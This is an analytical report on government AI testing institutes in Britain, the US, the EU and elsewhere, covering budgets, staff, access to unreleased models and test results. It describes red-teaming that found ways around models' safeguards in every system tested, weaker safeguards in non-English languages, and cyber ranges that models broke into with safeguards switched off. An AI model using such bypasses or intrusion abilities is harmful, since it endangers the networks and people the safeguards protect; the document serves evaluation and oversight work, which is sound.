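The Commission gave its fullest reply in June, when Virkkunen answered a parliamentary question from Piotr Müller, a Polish member. He had asked, after news of what Anthropic's Mythos could do, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She gave the staff numbers and said that ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, also provides support. She added that companies would have to comply from August with requests for information and, where necessary, access.

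The last part of her answer is weaker than it sounds. The law can require a lab to send documents to Brussels, but the lab can comply by sending 5,000 pages, and the safety unit's 40 people would have to find any weak tests described in them. The office also has to know what to ask about. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

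The UK institute's headcount alone is a poor standard for judging the AI Office, because much of the British institute's research has no counterpart in Brussels. If the office only had to check that companies had done the paperwork, 71 people might be enough. But checking paperwork isn't sufficient, because the law's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. The Future Society and two other groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, pointed this out in a November 2026 open letter and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

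### Buying expertise

The office can hire contractors for some of the expertise its staff lack. In 2025 it prepared a tender worth €9.08 million for outside help assessing the risks of general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the six contracts covered particular areas of risk, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth was for software to test AI agents. The total is about $10.7 million, slightly more than Congress gives the US institute in a year, though the European money probably has to cover more than a year.

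Contractors suit a small office because it may need a virologist for only two months, and because a firm can pay more than a grade 14 salary. However, the best testing firms may also work for the labs, as Pattern Labs did for Anthropic. The office still needs enough skilled staff to notice when a contractor has used poor tools and underestimated a model.

The Commission also appointed a panel of 60 independent scientists in June 2026 for two-year terms (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). They can question the office's methods and warn it about risks, but they have other jobs and can't replace people who run tests every day.

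### Seven smaller institutes

Figures for the other national institutes are incomplete. Most of the sums below come from launch announcements, so later budgets may differ, and some cover a larger programme than just the institute.

| Institute and start date | Parent body | Money | Staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | No figure | About 30, with a long-term goal of about 200 (late 2025) | Testing guides, coordination between ministries |
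| Singapore, May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million for the whole centre (2022) | No figure | Test methods, tests in several languages |
| Canada, November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years (2024) | No figure | Research grants, government projects |
| South Korea, November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | No figure | Target of about 30 (2025) | Risk assessment, policy research |
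| France, January 2025 | Defence and economic officials jointly | No figure | Drawn from four existing bodies | Coordinating public experts |
| India, January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission | ₹204.6 million, about $2.4 million, for the mission's safety programme (2024) | No figure | University projects |
| Australia, announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million (2025) | No figure | Testing, advice to regulators |

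There is no figure for the compute reserved for testing at any of the seven. India's institute can presumably use some of the chips that the IndiaAI Mission makes available to researchers and start-ups, but its share can't be worked out from the total, just as the UK institute's can't be worked out from the £1.5 billion.

The Canadian institute's planned budget comes to C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million. That is around 70% of the US institute's present allocation, although Canada's economy is less than a tenth the size of the American one. Canada spends much of the money on outside researchers, so it has gained more knowledge about AI safety than capacity to test new models.

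France's institute brings together the national cyber security agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government data unit, without creating a new organisation. This gave it experienced security staff at once and cost little. But each body has other work, and its staff answer to managers who may need them for that work when a lab offers two weeks of access to a new model.

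South Korea's institute is small, but unlike the British and American institutes, it is provided for by law, in the AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 2026. This would make it harder for a future government to abolish, although the NIST dismissals showed that staff can lose their jobs even when a law protects their office.

### Testing together

In November 2024 the US government hosted the first meeting of an international network of institutes. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, as the British and American institutes had already done with their own names. The UK institute also became the network's coordinator.

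In the members' first joint test, a pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to find out whether separate teams would get the same results. Small differences in method affected the scores, so scores from different institutes weren't automatically comparable.

Singapore led a larger exercise in 2025 on whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. The institutes translated prompts into languages including Japanese, Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu, and tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 of them. A model graded the answers, and people who spoke the languages checked the grades. The safeguards were often somewhat weaker in languages other than English. A third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyber security.

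The language exercise is the strongest argument for pooling, because no single institute, even the British one, is likely to employ safety testers fluent in all those languages. Pooling can also help with repeated trials. Five institutes making 30 attempts each would have 150, about as many as testers need to detect a 2% success rate, provided they used the same tools and settings. Shared software such as the UK institute's Inspect makes that much easier, because a small institute can run a test that someone else spent five months building.

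#### Access and secrecy

All of this assumes that every institute can get the model. Llama and the Chinese model Kimi K3 were easy to share because anyone could download them. But for an unreleased model, OpenAI makes a separate agreement with each government, and the UK institute can't pass its access on to the South Korean institute. In 2024, the UK and US institutes tested some models together before release, but each had its own agreement with the developer.

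Europe's experience with Mythos fits this pattern. The EU and France both belonged to the network, but European officials still depended on Anthropic for access to the model, which the company offered directly to ENISA.

Secrecy is a harder problem than access. Governments share their classified knowledge about weapons with few allies. Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia belong to an intelligence alliance and might be able to work together on tests that draw on this knowledge, but Japan and South Korea are not members. A small institute outside the alliance might be told that a model had failed a British biology test but not which questions it had answered, so it would have to take the result on trust.

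Pooling therefore can't replace national capacity for the tests that governments care about most, but it gives smaller countries some protection when a larger country's institute runs into trouble. When the US institute stopped publishing reports on American models, the British reports remained available to everyone. This protection lasts only while at least one well-funded member keeps its access and its freedom to publish, and currently that member is mostly the UK institute.

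A treaty could remove the need for separate agreements. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. But the Trump administration opposes international regulation, and most of the labs are American. Even without the United States, such a body could make testing a condition of selling in its members' markets, as the EU can, but it would then need many more testers than the AI Office has now.

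## What the institutes' tests show about their expertise

Between 10 and 13 November 2026, the UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and confirmed the company's warning that the model is extremely good at breaking into computer networks. The US institute has published nothing comparable on an American model since June. Test results are better evidence of expertise than budgets or headcounts, though it is easy to read too much into them.

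Finding problems that a lab's own team seems to have missed doesn't by itself show that an institute has closed the gap that matters. The lab must really have missed them, and finding them must have taken skill and not just a second look. The institute must also be able to tell when no problems are left, and labs must keep handing over their models. The British results are fairly good evidence of skill but much weaker evidence that the institute could vouch for a safe model, and events in 2026 showed that access can stop at short notice.

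### Weaknesses in the labs' safeguards

A vulnerability in a safeguard is a way of getting a model to do something the safeguard should block. The UK institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), which cites the annual accounts of the institute's parent department. Two lab documents, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, credit the UK institute with several of them and the US institute with none, as Transformer pointed out in July 2026.

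The credits are good evidence that the institutes found real problems, since a lab has little reason to credit a government for a false alarm. They are weaker evidence that the lab's own testers had missed these problems, because the lab may have already known about a weakness or left a whole category of testing to outsiders.

Finding a weakness also isn't unusual. The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report draws on two years of testing in areas including cyber security, chemistry and biology. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. If every model has a weakness, a competent team with enough time should find one. But the institute found that safeguards were improving, so finding a weakness in a 2026 model probably took more skill than finding one in a 2024 model.

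When an institute finds weaknesses that a lab missed, the news isn't entirely good, because it can mean that many more remain unfound. In an invented example, a lab's team finds 20 weaknesses in a new model, and the institute, searching separately, finds 12. If ten of the institute's 12 are also on the lab's list, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 12 / 10, or 24. The two teams have found 22 between them, which is nearly all. If only three are on the lab's list, the estimate is 20 × 12 / 3, or 80, and the teams have found just 29.

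The institute looks better if the overlap is smaller, because it then found nine weaknesses, rather than two, that the lab missed. But the model would also have about 51 weaknesses that neither team found. This estimate uses the method biologists use to count fish in a lake, and it tends to be too low here because both teams find the easy weaknesses first. A count of credits can't show how large the overlap was.

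A weakness that testers find can remain useful in later rounds of testing. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a programme of internal and external testing in which the company fixes weaknesses and retests the model against those found in earlier rounds. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists attempts to exploit such weaknesses much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It attributes part of the improvement to new training techniques, so outside testing does not account for all of it.

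The lack of credits for the US institute in the two documents is fair evidence that it produced less on safeguards, but only weak evidence that its testers are less able. According to Transformer, the UK institute has been "more adept" at this work and routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies overlook. But the US institute has less than a third of the UK institute's staff, concentrates on what models can do in areas such as weapons and cyberattacks, and may pass some findings to labs through classified channels.

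### Zero Energy

A cyber range is a simulated network that people or models can practise attacking. Zero Energy, the UK institute's hardest range, imitates a company that follows many recommended security practices. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin.

The builders of the institute's earlier ranges included a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy has no planted path. This makes a success more impressive but a failure harder to interpret, because the network might have had no way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, so a way in existed and GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to find it.

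Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability. A model with a true success rate of 78% would manage that only about 5% of the time, so the real rate under these conditions is probably higher. The institute also examined how the models got in, which a record of successes and failures would not show. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before.

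The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. The network also had no active defenders. A real company's security staff might have noticed an intruder during the 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed, though its fastest run took only five hours and 18 minutes.

A setup error also gave the models more starting access than the institute had intended. They could skip some of the early work, so the network was easier to break into than its design suggests. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed, the comparison between the models is still valid. Making this mistake after five months of work and an outside review counts slightly against the institute's expertise, but the institute disclosed it, which makes its other results easier to trust.

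OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber security, the top level in its framework, and the institute said its results supported that rating, so Zero Energy is not an example of an institute finding something a lab had missed. Outside confirmation is still useful, because a company might exaggerate its model's abilities to attract attention or understate them to avoid a delay.

The institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and published its findings on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. OpenAI could have used the results in deciding whether to release the model, but customers and Parliament could not see them until afterwards.

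### Tests that stop being hard

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an article on the institute's two earlier cyber ranges, gives the results for a newer version of Mythos and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Range | What it imitates | Model | Successful runs |
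|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
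| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In about seven months, models went from sometimes completing the small network to completing the hardened one every time. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." His surprise suggests that even a well-staffed institute can misjudge how fast models are improving. Labs' evaluators can try a new test on early copies of the next model, while an institute usually has to design tests for models it hasn't seen.

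The older results also show that ten attempts can't establish much. The newer Mythos succeeded six times and the earlier one three times. If the two versions were equally good, nine successes in 20 attempts would still put the newer one at least that far ahead about 18% of the time.

GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy about 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, which took a median of 42.6 hours. But because the newer model always passes, the test can no longer measure how much harder a network it could break into. AISI would have to build a harder range to find out, perhaps with people or software defending it. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test those of other labs.

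Replacing tests takes a lot of work. The AI Security Institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, using sets of tests that took its staff thousands of hours to build. It combines several methods because no single test gives a full view of a model's risks. Each method needs updating as models improve, and much of the institute's effort therefore goes into maintaining its existing expertise.

### Research across companies

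Some of the UK institute's best work compares different companies' models rather than looking for what a lab missed. To compare open and closed models on cyber tasks, its researchers had to run similar tests on many companies' models over a long period. A lab can test its rivals' public models, but it rarely gets access to them before release or without safeguards.

The institute measured a lag of four to seven months for open models on other cyber tasks. If the same lag applied to Zero Energy, a model that anyone can download would match GPT-6.2 Astra on it between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. The lag may change, but this estimate gives the government a rough idea of how long companies have to improve their defences. The developer's own test of a single model can't provide that.

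The AI Security Institute also ran large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and published the results in *Science*. The journal's reviewers apply standards that a government report or a system card doesn't have to meet, so the study is good evidence that some of the institute's staff can do research at the level of a leading university. It is weaker evidence that they can test an unreleased model in four days. The institute has also signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which suggests that the lab expects to learn something from the collaboration.

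### The US institute's published work

The American institute's assessments of Chinese models are evidence of ordinary technical competence. In the joint American and British test of Kimi K3, the strongest American models already completed 89% of the steps, so the test will soon be more useful for tracking Chinese models than for measuring the most capable ones.

Anyone can download these Chinese models, so the US institute can test them without a company's permission and for as long as it likes. The assessments therefore don't show how well the institute can check an American lab's claims about an unreleased model. American businesses still get information from them that Chinese developers have little reason to publish.

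The US institute gets DualChem, a chemistry exam, from a partner, Scale AI. Specialists wrote the 600 questions, on subjects such as designing molecules, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. With that many questions, chance alone would move a score by about four percentage points either way, so the gap of about 17 points between the typical model and the best is too large to be explained by chance.

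Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, told FedScoop that the researchers did not find that models refused more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, as they would expect a model to do.

It's hard to say how much of this expertise belongs to the US institute. Fenkell, Scale's policy chief, said the company knew how to build good tests, while the government understood the risks and could bring people together. The government also chose chemistry as the subject. This division of labour is reasonable for a small institute, but it makes DualChem better evidence of Scale's ability to write exams than of the institute's. Scale and the institute announced their partnership in February 2025 and published this first exam 20 months later.

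The institute's most important work may be secret. Transformer's sources said it was still testing frontier models as it always had. The tests may not have got worse since officials ordered it to stop publishing, but outsiders can't judge them. The public can't tell a lab's claim that passed a good secret test from one that nobody checked.

### Access in practice

The version of a model that a lab supplies limits what testers can learn. The four days of testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy showed what the model could do, but not whether its safeguards would hold. The institute was also testing a pre-release version, so if OpenAI changed the model before launch, the results may not fully apply to the public version.

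Oliver Ilott, then the UK institute's director, told a standards conference that developers submitted their models because they wanted to hear about problems in their software, according to MLex. That is a good reason to accept a test when a company has time to fix the problems, but a weaker one when a rival is about to launch or the company expects an unwelcome result.

The UK institute's access to new models proved fragile in September 2026. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Andy Burnham about it in the Commons. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had finished their own reviews.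 Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle. This makes some sense, because officials will want to fix any flaws a model can find in software the government uses before many other people have the model. But Britain is a close ally with a record of testing such models, and a delay also means finding weaknesses that affect Americans later.

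The administration later reversed its position, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a softer stance on international AI safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is more than four times as long as the institute spent on GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so such a pause could easily cover the whole testing period for a new model.

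The UK institute had the same staff, budget and test networks throughout those 17 days. Its skill gave the labs a reason to cooperate, but the institute couldn't overrule a request from the labs' own government.

### Influence on decisions

The UK institute's results have affected the UK government's advice. In April 2026 ministers wrote to business leaders about the growing risk of cyberattacks and cited the institute's analysis of models such as Mythos, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences immediately.

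Its influence on releases is harder to establish. Labs fix some of the weaknesses it finds, which may make a release safer without delaying it. In the clearest recent case of a lab holding a model back, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra on its own judgement that the model didn't meet the company's standards.

The US government intervened in releases in 2026, but its testing institute had little to do with those decisions. After the White House first reacted to Mythos, Politico named seven officials who had taken part in the discussions, and none worked at the institute. Chris Fall, its director at the time, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Transformer reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company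 on restoring access.

In July, CNBC reported that the administration had also begun to decide which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) includes a White House official's denial that the government approves private companies' releases. Whether or not they formally approve releases, officials who control access to a model need to know what it can do. The US institute's absence from the main discussions therefore reflects its political weakness more than any lack of skill. Transformer expected it to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards the White House was drafting, so it may yet gain more influence.

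### The debate over the UK institute's purpose

In October 2026 The House, a magazine about Parliament, asked whether the UK institute was still fit for purpose. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) credited the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful AI agents, but said it was "treading a delicate path" amid growing calls for regulation.

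The institute needs the labs' goodwill. If it publicly demanded powers over them, they might cooperate less before Parliament had passed any law. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has said that the government would consider making pre-release testing compulsory if that proved the best way to protect the public, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. He also called Britain's early access "really, really unique" and said that only the United States had the same.

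A legal duty would make it harder for a lab to refuse, at least if it wanted to sell in Britain. It would also change the testers' job. Labs that now volunteer information in the hope of useful advice might start sending only what the law required, as they can with the EU's AI Office. A British law would not settle what a lab should do if the American government told it to wait.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They think it could help British testing companies set standards and win government contracts. They also think it could do more research on verifying AI systems and tracing what AI agents do. They warn against overstretching its technical staff, but their own plan carries that risk, since researchers helping testing companies would be unavailable to build the successor to Zero Energy. Still, the research on verification and tracing would continue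 through another 17-day interruption, while pre-release testing would stop.

Members of Parliament have had trouble examining the institute. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete to press for a meeting it had first requested in July. The institute had confirmed the request only that week. The delay is a minor failing in a busy summer, but a body that relies on secret access and has no law defining its duties ought to make time for legislators. Another parliamentary letter, on the UK Parliament website, asked the government how confident it was in the labs' own tests after the Hugging Face break-in, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

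On 29 November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Burnham, which his office published the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the same day that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

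If the institute is right, more money and better access would help it find more weaknesses but would not let it confirm that a much more powerful model was safe. The labs' own evaluation teams have the same problem, because nobody has yet found a method that could confirm this.
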